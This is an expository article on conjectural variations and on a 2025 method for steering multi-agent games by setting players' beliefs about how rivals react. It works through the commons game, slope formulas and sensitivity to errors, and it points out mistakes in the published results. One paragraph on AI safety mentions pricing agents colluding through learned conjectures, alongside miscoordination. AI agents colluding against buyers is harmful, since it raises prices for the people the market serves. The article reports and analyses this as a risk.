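# Steering multi-agent systems by setting agents' beliefs about each other's reactions

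## What a belief about a rival's reaction does to an equilibrium

A conjectural variation is a player's belief about how a rival's action will change when the player changes its own. Economists came up with the idea in the 1920s to describe two sellers sharing a market. The belief alone can change the outcome. With the same costs and customers, a seller who expects the competitor to cut its output in response produces far more than one who expects the competitor to match every increase.

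If beliefs help select the outcome, anyone who could set the beliefs could select it too. *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) works out a version of this idea. A coordinator outside the game chooses a target, the joint action it wants the players to reach, and gives each player a belief about the others that leads the player there. The players still pursue their own payoffs.

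### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff function for each. A player's payoff function turns everyone's actions into one number, which the player tries to maximize. In many games the actions are continuous, meaning that a player can choose any value in a range, such as how many litres to sell, how much fish to catch or what price to charge.

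The oldest worked example is Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Two owners of mineral springs sell identical water that costs them nothing to produce. Suppose they sell amounts x₁ and x₂ at a price of 1 − x₁ − x₂, so more water from either owner lowers the price for both. Owner 1's payoff is x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂).

If owner 2 sells 0.2, owner 1's payoff is x₁(0.8 − x₁), which is highest at x₁ = 0.4, so 0.4 is owner 1's best response. In general, the best response to x₂ is (1 − x₂)/2. When both owners sell 1/3, each amount is a best response to the other. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither owner can gain by changing its own amount while the other's stays fixed. Each owner earns 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or about 0.111.

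Both owners could earn more. If each sold 1/4, the price would rise to 1/2 and each would earn 1/8, or 0.125. This is the welfare optimum, the joint action with the highest total payoff for the players. Here it is also the outcome a cartel would choose, because the people buying the water, who would prefer a lower price, don't count as players. But 1/4 is not a best response to 1/4. An owner who takes the other's 1/4 as fixed does best by selling 3/8, which raises its own earnings to about 0.141 and cuts the other's to about 0.094. Selling more water lowers the price for both owners, but each considers only its own share of the loss.

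### Bowley's conjecture

All of that arithmetic assumes that owner 1 treats x₂ as a constant when it considers selling a little more.

Arthur Bowley, an English statistician and economist, dropped the assumption in *The mathematical groundwork of economics* (1924). He added a term to each duopolist's condition for maximum profit, for the change in the other's output per unit change in its own. To solve the equations, one has to know one producer's output as a function of the other's, and Bowley wrote that "this depends on what each producer thinks the other is likely to do" (quoted in Holloway, 1995, *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies*).

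The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch coined the term "conjectural variations" in 1933. He distinguished conjectural coefficients from factual ones, which express what really happens. Economists long disagreed about whether the two should match, and *The escape from conjectural variations* (Giocoli, 2005) traces that dispute from Bowley to 1949.

A conjecture is a player's belief about a rival's action as a function of the player's own action. The simplest conjecture is linear, and its slope, called the conjectural slope and written b, is how much the player believes the rival's action changes per unit change in its own. RBB Economics' *Conjectural Variations and Competition Policy* (2011), a report for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, gives a numerical example in which a firm considers cutting its output by 100 units. If the firm expects its rival to add 60 units, the slope is −0.6, and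 the cut looks less worthwhile because the rival would undo most of its effect on the price. If it expects the rival to cut 50 units as well, the slope is 0.5 and the cut looks more attractive.

A conjectural variations equilibrium is a set of actions in which each player's action is best given its conjecture about how the others would react. *Exploring Duopoly Markets with Conjectural Variations* (Julien, Musy and Saidi, 2014) draws each firm's conjecture as a line through the equilibrium point, so a firm that stays there sees its rival producing exactly what it expected. Nothing contradicts its belief about how the rival would react to a change in output as long as neither firm makes one.

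Three slopes reproduce the three standard outcomes of duopoly theory.

With b = 0, each firm expects no reaction. This is the ordinary Nash assumption, and it gives Cournot's outcome of 1/3 each.

With b = −1, each firm expects that for every unit it adds, its rival will withdraw one. It therefore believes that it cannot affect total output or the price, so it keeps expanding as long as the price exceeds the cost of another unit. Because both firms do this, the price falls to that cost, as it does under perfect competition. Rasmusen (1999), in *Conjectural Variation*, warns against confusing the two situations. Sellers in a perfectly competitive market are right to ignore their effect on the price because they are so small, whereas a duopolist with b = −1 is large and ignores its effect only because it believes the other firm will cut output to compensate.

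With b = +1, each firm expects its rival to match any change in output unit for unit. Each therefore expects selling more to lower the price about as much as if a cartel had raised output at both firms. The two settle on the cartel's output of 1/4 each without making an agreement or exchanging messages.

The slope b can also take other values. Rasmusen imagines Britain choosing its oil output while facing the OPEC cartel. With a slope of 0.5, Britain expects OPEC to follow an increase with a smaller one, and with a slope of 10, it expects OPEC to flood the market in response.

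### The commons game

Morri and colleagues apply the idea to a problem in which restraint benefits everybody concerned. Two players draw on a shared resource of size K, say a fishing ground. They take x₁ and x₂, and player 1 receives

ln(x₁) + ln(K − x₁ − x₂),

with the matching expression for player 2. The first term rewards the player's own share and the second rewards what is left in the ground. The natural logarithm, ln, climbs more and more slowly as its argument grows and drops without limit as its argument approaches zero, so a player wants some of each and dreads having none of either.

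Now give both players a conjecture with slope b. If player 1 takes a tiny amount more, it believes that the remaining stock will shrink by 1 + b times that amount: its own extra catch, plus b times as much from player 2. The rate at which its payoff seems to change is therefore

1/x₁ − (1 + b)/(K − x₁ − x₂).

At the best action this rate is zero, which means that

K − x₁ − x₂ = (1 + b)x₁.

The players have the same payoff function and the same slope, so in equilibrium they take the same amount. Writing x for both x₁ and x₂,

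K − 2x = (1 + b)x,

and collecting the terms in x gives K = (3 + b)x, or

x = K/(3 + b).

For any b above −1, the payoff the player imagines has a single peak, so this point is its maximum. In the table, K = 1. The payoffs are negative because they are logarithms of fractions, and values closer to zero are better.

| Conjectural slope b | What each player expects if it takes one unit more | Each takes | Left over | Payoff to each | Outcome |
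|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other takes one more | 1/4 | 1/2 | −2.079 | Welfare optimum |
| 0 | The other does not react | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2.197 | Nash equilibrium |
| −1/2 | The other takes half a unit less | 0.4 | 0.2 | −2.526 | Heavier use than at Nash |
| −1 | The other takes one less | 1/2 | 0 | No lower limit | Resource exhausted |

The last row is a limit. When b is exactly −1, a player thinks that the stock will stay the same however much it takes, so it always prefers to take more and the condition for a best action has no solution. As b falls towards −1, each player's take approaches one half and the payoffs fall without bound.

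Someone maximising the two payoffs together counts the loss of each unit of stock twice, because it leaves less for both players. The condition for the joint maximum is therefore 1/x = 2/(K − 2x). A self-interested player with b = 1 has the same condition, because it expects the stock to shrink by two units whenever it takes one. This is why a slope of 1 leads exactly to the optimum: the player's belief about the rival's action has the same effect on its choice as concern for the rival's payoff would.

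Making players more optimistic about matching helps only up to a point. At b = 3, each player takes only 1/6, 2/3 stays in the ground, and each receives −2.197, the same as at the Nash equilibrium, so a coordinator that raises b too far can lose everything it gained.

The commons game is mathematically equivalent to the water duopoly. The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so player 1's payoff is the logarithm of x₁(K − x₁ − x₂), which for K = 1 is the spring owner's profit. The Nash payoff of −2.197 is ln(1/9), and the optimal payoff of −2.079 is ln(1/8). Julien and colleagues' general solution for two firms therefore reduces to the same 1/(3 + b), measured as a share of competitive output, when the slopes are equal. They also solve the case b = −1/2, in which each firm believes it is the leader and expects the other to cut its output in response. Each then produces 2/5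 of competitive output, an outcome called Stackelberg warfare after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets with leaders and followers in the 1930s.

So the same belief that preserves a fishery also makes buyers of water pay too much. The mathematics of steering does not distinguish between these outcomes. Whether a target should be called an optimum depends on who the game affects besides its players.

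The belief matters more in larger groups. With n players, each expecting every other player to react with slope b, the same steps give x = K/(n + 1 + (n − 1)b). Ten players with b = 0 take 10/11 of the resource between them. With b = 1 they take half, which is the optimum for any number of players.

### The coordinator's problem

A coordinator can use the formula in reverse to find the slope that produces a chosen outcome. For each of the two players to take x, both need to hold the slope b = K/x − 3. With K = 1 and a target of 0.3 each, that slope is 1/3. Every equal division that leaves something in the ground has its own slope. In *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne (2025) repeat the general result from the earlier literature that, for any point in a game, some set of conjectures makes it an equilibrium.

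The coordinator must therefore find a target and a set of conjectures such that each player picks its part of the target when it maximises its own payoff under its conjecture. The coordinator sets only what the players believe about one another; their payoffs stay the same, and they still choose their own actions.

Economists have mostly seen this flexibility as a weakness. RBB Economics lists it among three standing criticisms of the approach, since a theory that can produce almost any outcome predicts very little. Another criticism is that players in a one-shot game with simultaneous choices have no opportunity to react, so a belief in reactions looks odd. The third is that firms end up "right for the wrong reasons", because they are correct about what their rivals do but generally mistaken about what those rivals would do after a change.

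The same argument came up earlier in work on shared resources. In 1983 Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler proposed analysing them with non-zero conjectures. A book from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, rejects the proposal as ad hoc, partly because it is unclear whether the conjectures come from past experience, institutions or talks before the game. The book also objects that a player who knows about the others' mistaken expectations can usually exploit those expectations.

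Adding a coordinator answers two of these objections. The lack of predictive power is no longer a problem, because a designer wants a wide choice of outcomes, and the question of where the conjectures come from is settled, because the coordinator supplies them. The objection about exploitation, if anything, gets stronger. A mistaken belief that a firm arrives at by accident is mainly of theoretical interest, but a player has a reason to stop listening to a coordinator that plants one deliberately.

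Other steering methods change different parts of the game. Mechanism design changes the rules, for example by giving each boat in the fishing ground a quota of K/4. Incentive design changes the payoffs, for example by charging for each unit caught. Both require some power over the players, to enforce the quota or collect the charge. Belief-setting requires no such power, and Morri and colleagues also point to a computational advantage. Once a player has a fixed conjecture, it can replace the others' actions with its own predictions of them, so the game splits into separate optimisation problems that the players can solve in parallel. The drawback is that only the belief keeps a player at the target.

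Equilibrium selection also matters for AI safety. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that several agents together can show capabilities or goals that none of them has alone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion, cascading failures, information leaks and miscoordination, in which agents work at cross-purposes, among the hazards that tests of single agents cannot predict. The commons game is a small example of miscoordination, since the two players waste the resource even though nothing is wrong with either of them. A coordinator that can neither rewrite the agents' objectives nor police their actions may still be able to influence what they expect of each other. Some agents may also behave as if they held conjectures that nobody gave them. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*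 (2026) shows that sellers who learn prices by experiment can reach a conjectural variations equilibrium through the way they experiment and the feedback they receive, without any psychological belief in the model. Influencing expectations can also serve a cartel, because a conjectured slope of +1 between pricing agents produces the collusion that the taxonomy lists as a hazard.

Anyone who wants to steer agents by setting their beliefs has to settle five questions in order. The first is which beliefs support the target, and whether the coordinator has enough information to compute them. The second is whether those beliefs are true, in the sense that a rival would really react as the player expects. In the commons game, a player with b = 0 responds to a larger catch by taking less, the opposite of matching. The third is whether the coordinator can install the beliefs in the agents, whether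 these are learning algorithms or language models. The fourth is whether the beliefs will last once the agents gather experience of their own. The fifth is who gains by cheating. In Julien and colleagues' profit formula, a firm's profit falls as its own conjectural slope rises and grows as its rival's does, which suggests that each player would want the other to hold the belief.

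## Choosing a target and computing the beliefs that support it

Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues treat choosing a target and choosing beliefs as one optimisation problem. When each player chooses a single number, a short formula gives the beliefs. The formula works for almost any target, including a wrong one. In some games, a small error in the belief moves a player's choice far from the coordinator's target.

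### The coordinator's optimisation

The coordinator has its own objective, F(x), which scores every joint action x. F could be the sum of the players' payoffs, but the method doesn't require the coordinator to be benevolent. The coordinator looks for the joint action with the highest score, subject to two conditions on each player's conjecture.

Zeroth-order consistency requires each player's conjecture about the other to be correct at the target. When player 1 plays its part of the target, it must expect player 2 to play the other part, and player 2 must expect the same of player 1. A belief that fails this test has a discrepancy cost, which is the difference between the payoff the player expects and the payoff it receives. A player could notice this difference as soon as it reached the target.

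The player uses its conjecture to predict the payoff of each action it might take. First-order consistency requires this predicted payoff to be flat at the target, so that neither a slightly higher nor a slightly lower action seems to offer an immediate gain.

With J₁ and J₂ for the two payoff functions and γ₁ and γ₂ for the two conjectures, the coordinator's problem is to maximise F(x₁, x₂) over the actions and the conjectures, subject to

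γ₁(x₁) = x₂ and γ₂(x₂) = x₁,

and

dJ₁(x₁, γ₁(x₁))/dx₁ = 0 and dJ₂(γ₂(x₂), x₂)/dx₂ = 0.

In the centralised procedure, the coordinator solves this problem and sends each player its conjecture, and the players then maximise their imagined payoffs separately.

The first condition appears in earlier work. *Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (2009) defines a conjectural equilibrium as a joint action together with a set of beliefs that agree with the outcome of play. It credits Wellman and others with using beliefs about competitors' reactions to avoid harmful Nash outcomes. Morri and colleagues add a party that chooses the beliefs, and prove that suitable beliefs exist under standard regularity assumptions about the game.

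They contrast this proof with earlier results on conjectural variations, where existence was hard to establish and needed strong assumptions. A conjecture that only has to be right at one point is much easier to find, but much of the earlier work required more than that. For example, *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues, 2023) studies equilibria of two-player games in which beliefs match the players' real reactions. Even when costs are quadratic, characterising these equilibria requires algebraic Riccati equations, a class of matrix equations from control theory.

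### A formula for the slope

Suppose player 1's conjecture is the straight line a + bx₁. If it raises x₁ slightly, it expects its payoff to change both because its own action has changed and because x₂ will change by b times as much. The total rate of change is

∂J₁/∂x₁ + b × ∂J₁/∂x₂.

Here ∂J₁/∂x₁ is the effect of player 1's action on its own payoff while player 2's action stays fixed, and ∂J₁/∂x₂ is the effect of player 2's action while player 1's stays fixed. First-order consistency sets the total to zero at the target, so

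b = −(∂J₁/∂x₁) / (∂J₁/∂x₂).

The intercept follows from zeroth-order consistency. The line has to pass through the target (x₁\*, x₂\*), so a = x₂\* − bx₁\*.

In the commons game with K = 1, the welfare optimum is 1/4 each. At that point, the derivative of player 1's payoff is 1/x₁ − 1/(1 − x₁ − x₂) = 4 − 2 = 2 with respect to its own action and −1/(1 − x₁ − x₂) = −2 with respect to player 2's action. The formula gives b = 1, the same slope as before, with an intercept of a = 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. Player 1 then imagines a payoff of ln(x₁) + ln(1 − 2x₁), which peaks only at 1/4.

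The target need not treat the players equally. Suppose the coordinator wants player 1 to take 0.4 and player 2 to take 0.1. The formula gives slopes of 0.25 and 4, both with an intercept of zero, so player 1 believes player 2 always takes a quarter as much as it does, and player 2 believes player 1 always takes four times as much. Each player's imagined payoff peaks at the target. Player 1 receives −1.609 there and player 2 receives −2.996, well below the −2.197 that player 2 would get at the Nash equilibrium. Player 2 accepts this because it thinks taking more would make player 1 take far more.

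On a graph with axes x₁ and x₂, the joint actions that give player 1 the same payoff as the target form a curve. The formula gives the slope of that curve at the target, so player 1's conjecture is the curve's tangent there. Player 2's conjecture is the tangent to its own equal-payoff curve. At an efficient target, where neither player can gain without a loss to the other, the two curves touch and share a tangent. Along this shared tangent, player 1's slope is the change in x₂ per unit change in x₁ and player 2's is the inverse ratio, so the two slopes multiply to exactly 1. The slopes are 1 and 1 at the welfare optimum of the commons game, and 0.25 and 4 at the unequal target.

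Control engineers use the same tangent in reverse Stackelberg games. In these games, a leader announces a rule that makes its own action depend on the follower's, and chooses the rule so that the follower's best choice is the one the leader wants. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2016), in *Optimal affine leader functions in reverse Stackelberg games*, show that if the follower's equal-payoff curve is smooth at the target, a straight-line rule must lie along the curve's tangent there. The leader in their model carries out the rule, whereas a conjecture is only a belief, but the follower's calculation is the same. They also note that finding the leader's best outcome and best rule together is computationally very hard (at least strongly NP-hard). A common shortcut is to fix the desired outcome first and then look for a rule that leads to it.

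For each player, the formula requires two numbers, the effects of the two players' actions on that player's payoff at the target. A coordinator could estimate them without a complete model of the game, using small trial changes around the target, if it could get the players there. The formula fails only when the rival's action has no effect on the player's payoff at the target. In that case, no slope can offset an incentive to move, and if the player has no such incentive, any slope satisfies the condition.

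### Making sure that the flat point is a peak

A flat point can be a peak, a trough or neither. The function x³ is flat at zero but lower to the left and higher to the right, so someone who wants to maximise it has no reason to stop there.

Morri and colleagues therefore need another condition to prove that the players reach the target. Each player's imagined payoff must be pseudoconcave, which guarantees that any flat point is a global maximum. (They call the condition pseudo-convexity, the equivalent for players who minimise costs.) A pseudoconcave function doesn't have to curve downwards everywhere. In the commons game, the imagined payoff ln(x₁) + ln(1 − 2x₁) curves downwards everywhere, so it satisfies the condition.

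The condition depends on the conjecture as well as the game, so the coordinator has to check it for each target. Groot and colleagues work out exactly when a straight line is enough. The relevant set contains all outcomes that the follower likes at least as much as the target. The line must meet this set only at the target, because at any other meeting point the follower could do as well or better. For a leader that controls a single number, they prove that such a line exists only if the target sticks out from the set even after all its hollows are filled in.

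They illustrate the failure with the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimisation algorithms with banana-shaped level curves. Suppose that a follower chooses u, a leader chooses v, and the follower wants to minimise

(1 − u)² + 100(v − u²)².

Suppose the target is u = 0 and v = 1, on the concave side of the banana-shaped contour, where the follower's cost is 101. The tangent to the contour there has a slope of 0.01, so the leader announces v = 1 + 0.01u. Along this line, the follower's cost is flat at u = 0, but the target is a local maximum of that cost, so the follower does better by moving away. If it chooses u = 1, the leader responds with v = 1.01 and the follower's cost drops to 0.01.

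A curved rule such as v = 1 + 0.01u + 2u² solves the problem. Its slope at the target is the same, but the follower's cost now rises in both directions away from u = 0, so u = 0 is its best choice overall. A coordinator can also give players curved conjectures, but to choose the curve it needs to know their payoffs some distance from the target, where it may never have seen them play.

### A wrong target with working beliefs

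Morri and colleagues take their second example from Olsder (2010), in *About Nash, Stackelberg, Inverse Stackelberg and Conjectural Variations*. The game is meant to show that players with consistent conjectures, in the older sense of beliefs that match real reactions, can do better than at the Nash equilibrium. The payoffs, as Morri and colleagues print them, are

J₁ = (x₁ − 84)(−12.5x₁ + 21x₂ + 756)

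and

J₂ = (x₂ − 50)(24x₁ − 50x₂ + 560).

Each player gains when the other raises its action, and at the Nash equilibrium both actions are too low.

The reported Nash equilibrium is (123.98, 61.6), the equilibrium with consistent conjectures is (164.4, 81), and the welfare optimum is (300.04, 150.98). Solving for consistent conjectures leads to the second point, so it cannot reach the welfare optimum, and it requires solving a difficult set of equations involving the derivatives of the players' best responses. Conjecture design reaches the welfare optimum with two straight-line conjectures, whose slopes are 0.5564 for player 1 and 1.9959 for player 2.

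The reported results are inconsistent about the first coefficient in J₂. It is printed as 24, which gives the reported slope and payoffs for player 2, but the reported Nash equilibrium and welfare optimum are correct if it is 25. With 24 throughout, the Nash equilibrium is about (122.7, 60.0) and the welfare optimum is about (250.4, 125.6).

| Outcome, with the printed payoffs | x₁ | x₂ | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Total |
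|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 122.7 | 60.0 | 18,697 | 5,042 | 23,739 |
| Published target | 300.0 | 151.0 | 38,040 | 21,404 | 59,444 |
| Welfare optimum | 250.4 | 125.6 | 44,013 | 21,744 | 65,757 |

The published target is still much better than the Nash equilibrium, so the example's main point holds despite the error. But both players would do better at the true optimum, and with the published target they together lose almost a tenth of the available total.

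The procedure does not detect the mistake because its two consistency conditions test only whether beliefs support a target, not whether the target is a good one. The published conjectures pass through the published target, and each player's imagined payoff is flat there and at a maximum. Players who trusted these conjectures would settle at the wrong point, and each would see the other act exactly as expected.

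A coordinator could have caught this error by multiplying the slopes. The published slopes have a product of 1.11, so the target can't be efficient. The slopes for the true optimum are about 0.52 and 1.92, which multiply to 1 before rounding.

### How much a small error in the slope matters

The same game is extremely sensitive to errors in the beliefs. At the true optimum, player 1's conjecture is about −4.44 + 0.5195x₁. If player 1 substitutes this for x₂, it imagines the payoff

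(x₁ − 84)(662.7 − 1.59x₁),

which peaks at 250.4. The coefficient 1.59 is a small difference between two larger numbers. Player 1's own action lowers the second factor of its payoff by 12.5 per unit, and the reaction it expects from player 2 raises it by 21 × 0.5195, or about 10.9.

If the slope is 5% too high and the intercept is unchanged, the expected reaction contributes about 11.5 instead of 10.9, the difference shrinks from 1.59 to 1.04, and the peak moves from 250 to 359. If player 2 stays at 125.6, player 1 loses about 301,000 instead of gaining 44,013.

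When the slope is about 15% too high, the difference disappears. Player 1 then expects its payoff to keep rising however far it raises x₁, so there is no maximum. Player 2's conjecture is more sensitive to error. A 5% error moves player 2 from 126 to 281, and its maximum disappears at an error of about 8%.

Part of the deviation comes from the intercept. If player 1's slope is 5% too high but the line is shifted so that it still passes through the target, player 1 moves to about 294, less than half as far from the target as without the shift. A coordinator that is unsure of the slope should therefore define each line by its value at the target, and give players the target actions along with the slopes.

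The commons game is far less sensitive to errors in the slope. A player with b = 1.05 instead of 1, and the intercept still at zero, takes 0.244 instead of 0.25. The imagined payoff has a sharper peak in the commons game because the logarithm makes the payoff very low for both a tiny catch and a nearly empty fishing ground. In Olsder's game, the believed reaction cancels most of the loss from going too far, so the peak is broad and shallow. A coordinator should therefore check the curvature of the imagined payoff before relying on a computed slope, especially since a 5% error in either of the two effects in the formula produces an error of about 5% in the slope.

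Control theorists met the same problem in incentive design. In *A minimum sensitivity approach to incentive design problems*, Cansever and Basar (1982) considered a leader that doesn't know some parameters of a follower's cost function exactly, and proposed choosing the incentive rule partly to minimise its sensitivity to such errors. A straight-line conjecture about a single number can't be chosen this way, because the target fixes both the slope and the intercept. But Groot and colleagues show that a leader with more than one action variable usually has many rules that lead to the same target, and they suggest low sensitivity as a way to choose among them. Similarly, different beliefs can support the same target when a player has several rivals. In a three-player commons game, for example, only the sum of a player's two slopes matters to its choice.

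Curvature can also help when a player has one rival. Suppose player 1 in Olsder's game believed that player 2's response would fall further below the straight line as x₁ moved away from 250.4. Player 1's imagined payoff would then have a sharper peak, so the same error in the slope would move the peak less.

### Letting the players compute their own beliefs

The centralised procedure requires the coordinator to know every player's payoff function and compute every conjecture. In *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, Morri and colleagues study nearly the opposite case, in which several leaders face one follower and may know little or nothing about the other players' reactions. Each leader therefore forms its own conjectures and uses them to update its strategy.

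The steering paper offers a compromise in which the coordinator chooses the target x\* and tells each player only that player's payoff there. The player then looks for an action and a conjecture such that, at that action, the imagined payoff has zero slope and equals the announced payoff.

Morri and colleagues prove that these equations have a solution under the same assumptions as before. This follows because the conjecture that the centralised procedure would have supplied is a solution. They do not prove that the player will find this solution rather than another. With a straight-line conjecture, the player has two equations for three unknowns (its action, the intercept and the slope), which generally leaves a curve of solutions.

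The commons game shows how much can go wrong. With K = 1, the coordinator announces a payoff of −2.079, which is ln(1/8), the payoff at the welfare optimum. Suppose that a player believes that the other will take 0.5 − 0.5x when it takes x itself. It then expects 0.5(1 − x) to be left over, so it imagines a payoff of

ln(x) + ln(0.5(1 − x)).

This peaks at x = 1/2, where it equals ln(1/2 × 1/4) = ln(1/8). Both equations hold. But if two players reach this solution, each takes half of the resource while believing the other will take a quarter, so nothing is left.

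For any intercept a below 1, a conjecture with slope b = 2(1 − a)² − 1 satisfies the equations, and a player who holds it takes 1/(4(1 − a)). The next table lists some of these solutions. In every row, each player expects to receive −2.079.

| Intercept a | Slope b | Each takes | Payoff that each really receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 1/6 | −2.197 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | −2.079 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 1/3 | −2.197 |
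| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1/2 | No lower limit; the resource is exhausted |

In the third row, the players return to the Nash outcome while each believes that it is at the optimum. The solution a player finds depends on where its search starts and on the details of its algorithm.

The coordinator can remove the ambiguity in this game by announcing each player's target action as well as its target payoff. A player that knows it should take 1/4 and receive −2.079 can work out that the other must take 1/4 too, and then only the straight line with a = 0 and b = 1 fits. The coordinator has already computed the target actions, so it only needs to send one more number per player.

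Morri and colleagues call the scheme semi-decentralised because the coordinator still needs the payoff functions to compute what each player would receive at the target. They also consider full decentralisation, in which the coordinator knows only its own objective F, but they leave open how it should then choose the payoffs to announce. The coordinator can measure how far the overall score falls short of the score at the target, but it can't tell from this single number which player is off target or in which direction. Morri and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may be enough to correct the announced payoffs in symmetric games, and that other games will need richer feedback.

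Players won't necessarily report that a target is impossible. Suppose the coordinator announces a target payoff of −1.609 to both players of the commons game. They can't both get that much, since equal shares give at most −2.079. But if a player believes the other will always take a quarter as much as it does, it expects to get exactly −1.609 by taking 0.4. If both players believe this, they each take 0.4, leaving only 0.2, and each gets −2.526, which is less than at the Nash equilibrium.

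### Larger groups

Morri and colleagues test the two versions on a coordination game with up to 50 players. Player i has a personal target dᵢ and chooses a nonnegative contribution xᵢ. The player loses aᵢ times the squared difference between the average contribution and the average target, plus bᵢ for each unit by which xᵢ exceeds dᵢ. (These payoff weights aᵢ and bᵢ are unrelated to the intercept and slope of a conjecture.) Every player wants the average contribution to be close to the average target, but would prefer that the others contribute.

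In the symmetric case, all players have the same weights a and b. With N players, the average contribution falls short of the common target by Nb/(2a) at the Nash equilibrium and by b/(2a) at the welfare optimum. The Nash shortfall is therefore twice the optimal shortfall with two players and 50 times with 50, as long as contributions stay above zero.

They compare the centralised procedure with both consistency conditions, a centralised variant, and the decentralised version. The variant uses a different consistency condition in place of the requirement that each conjecture predict the others' actions correctly at the target. They ran all three on the same randomly parameterised game for each number of players and reported which did best.

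| Number of players | Best in symmetric games | Best in asymmetric games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Centralised, alternative condition | Centralised, both conditions |
| 5 | Centralised, alternative condition | Centralised, both conditions |
| 10 | Centralised, both conditions | Centralised, both conditions |
| 15 | Centralised, both conditions | Decentralised |
| 20, 30 and 50 | Decentralised | Decentralised |

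In the symmetric games, a solution better than the Nash equilibrium was found for every number of players. In many of the asymmetric games, the centralised approach didn't find an optimal solution, and in some of the largest it found no solution at all, whereas the decentralised approach always worked. This is encouraging after the counterexample in the commons game, because although several solutions may exist, the players' searches in these runs ended at useful ones.

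The published comparison lists only the winner in each case. It omits the payoffs, the gap between first and second place, the running times and how close the players came to the target. It also does not show how often each procedure would fail over many random games.

The symmetric case can also be solved exactly, without a numerical search. If every player believes that all the others will match its contribution, the payoff each player expects peaks exactly at the welfare optimum for any number of players. The right slope is therefore 1, as in the commons game. The decentralised version must then overtake the centralised one as N grows because of the numerical solver, which handles one player's actions and conjectures at a time in the decentralised version and all players' at once in the centralised one. Solving these smaller problems is a practical advantage, but it has little to do with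 which beliefs work better.

The asymmetric games have a Nash equilibrium in which only the player who wants the highest average contributes. Morri and colleagues report no equilibrium for these games, because players with different weights want different averages and can't all be satisfied. That argument rules out an equilibrium in which everyone contributes, but players can also contribute nothing. Suppose two players have a common target of 1 and a = 1, and a unit of contribution costs 0.2 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2. If player 1 contributes 1.6 and player 2 contributes nothing, neither can gain by changing, because player 1 has the average it wants and player 2 already has a higher average than it wants. Comparing the results with this equilibrium would have shown how much the designed conjectures improve the outcome.

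### What fast convergence means

Some games are hard for learning algorithms even when their equilibrium is obvious. For example, if two players choose actions x₁ and x₂, and receive x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ respectively, the only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) explain why the simplest learning rule, simultaneous gradient, doesn't find it. Each player adjusts its action in the direction that raises its own payoff, as if the other's action were fixed. Player 1 raises x₁ as long as x₂ is positive, and player 2 lowers x₂ as long as x₁ is positive. Whenever one action changes sign, the other player has to relearn its response, so the actions circle the equilibrium. With any fixed step size, they move further away from it.

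Several more elaborate rules deal with this cycling:

- In learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, a player assumes that its opponent is about to take one simple learning step and chooses its own action with that step in mind.
- Extragradient takes a trial step, measures the gradient at the new point and uses it to step from the old one.
- Optimistic gradient uses past gradients to predict the next one.
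- Symplectic gradient adjustment counteracts the part of the motion that makes the players rotate.

Morri and colleagues ran players that hold designed conjectures for 1,000 steps and compared them with all of these methods and with simultaneous gradient. The players with conjectures converged very quickly.

Player 1's conjecture is that x₂ will equal −x₁, and player 2's is that x₁ will equal x₂. Player 1 therefore imagines a payoff of −x₁² and player 2 imagines −x₂², each of which is highest at zero. If each player adjusts its action by half the slope of its imagined payoff, it reaches zero in one step.

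The slope formula can't supply these beliefs. At (0, 0) neither player's action affects either payoff, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and every slope satisfies the first-order condition. With the opposite slopes, the players would expect payoffs of x₁² and x₂² and move away from the equilibrium. Morri and colleagues pick the right pair by also requiring second-order consistency.

The comparison is uneven as a test of learning. LOLA and the other rules have to find the equilibrium from the payoffs and the opponent's moves. The players with conjectures don't need to observe each other at all, because the coordinator has already found the equilibrium and built it into their beliefs. Their speed is a benefit when the coordinator is right, but they are just as fast when it is wrong. For example, if player 1 believes x₂ will equal 2 − x₁, it expects a payoff of x₁(2 − x₁) and goes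 straight to x₁ = 1, whatever player 2 is doing.

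## Checking the beliefs against how rivals really react

At the optimum of the commons game with K = 1, each player takes 1/4 and believes that the other would match any change. Each is right about how much the other takes. Player 1 could test its belief by taking 0.28 instead. If player 2 notices, keeps its slope of 1 and recalculates its best action, it takes 0.24 rather than the 0.28 that player 1 expected.

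The reaction depends on what the coordinator gave player 2. If player 2 holds a whole line, believing that player 1 always takes as much as it does, it uses this prediction in place of player 1's real action and takes 1/4 whatever player 1 does, so its real reaction is zero. If it holds only a slope, it starts from player 1's current action and expects changes from there, which is how it arrives at 0.24. The belief that player 1 matches it is false in both cases. Most research on whether conjectures are true concerns players that hold only a slope.

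### Beliefs that match real reactions

*Duopoly models with consistent conjectures* (Bresnahan, 1981) proposed a way to choose among possible conjectures. A conjecture is consistent if its slope equals the slope of the rival's actual reaction at the equilibrium, given the rival's own conjecture. *Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability* (Müller and Normann, 2005) traces the definition back to Wassily Leontief in 1936.

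In the commons game, a player 2 with slope b chooses x₂ so that K − x₁ − x₂ = (1 + b)x₂. Solving for x₂ gives

x₂ = (K − x₁)/(2 + b),

so the real reaction slope is −1/(2 + b). When player 1 takes more, less is left in the ground, each remaining unit becomes more valuable, and player 2 cuts back. A consistent slope has to satisfy b = −1/(2 + b), which rearranges to (b + 1)² = 0. The only solution is b = −1, the slope at which the players exhaust the resource.

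For every believed slope above −1, the real slope is lower than the believed one. For example, players with b = 1 react with a slope of −1/3. The ordinary Nash assumption also fails the test, because players who expect no reaction react with a slope of −1/2.

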